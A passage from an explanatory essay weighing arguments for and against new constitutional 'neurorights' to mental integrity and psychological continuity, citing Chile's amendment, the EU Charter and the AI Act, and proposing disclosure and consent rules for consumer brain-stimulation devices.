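Supporters argue that older laws protect the body and personal data but not the mind. Someone might change a person's preferences without visibly injuring them or taking any data. A constitutional right would also apply to governments, including police forces and armies, which consumer law often does not cover. Chile's amendment gave the country's Supreme Court a specific text to apply before anyone had been seriously injured.

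Opponents reply that the important rights already exist. International human rights law protects freedom of thought and privacy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects mental as well as physical integrity. Adding new rights could weaken the existing ones by implying that they do not cover the brain. Some of the proposals are also vague. A strict right to psychological continuity could obstruct the treatment of depression, which is meant to change how a person feels. A clinic also could not rely on it to decide whether the woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder should keep her stimulator.

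Opponents of new rights are more convincing about removal and abandonment, because a compulsory support fund could pay for batteries, servers and surgery, which a right to psychological continuity would not. Supporters have a better case on stimulation and influence, where the AI Act's ban requires significant harm and the American neural-data laws cover only data. Lawmakers could close much of that gap without a new constitutional right. They could require makers of consumer devices that deliberately alter brain activity to disclose what the devices are meant to change, obtain consent for it, and report harmful effects on mood or behaviour.
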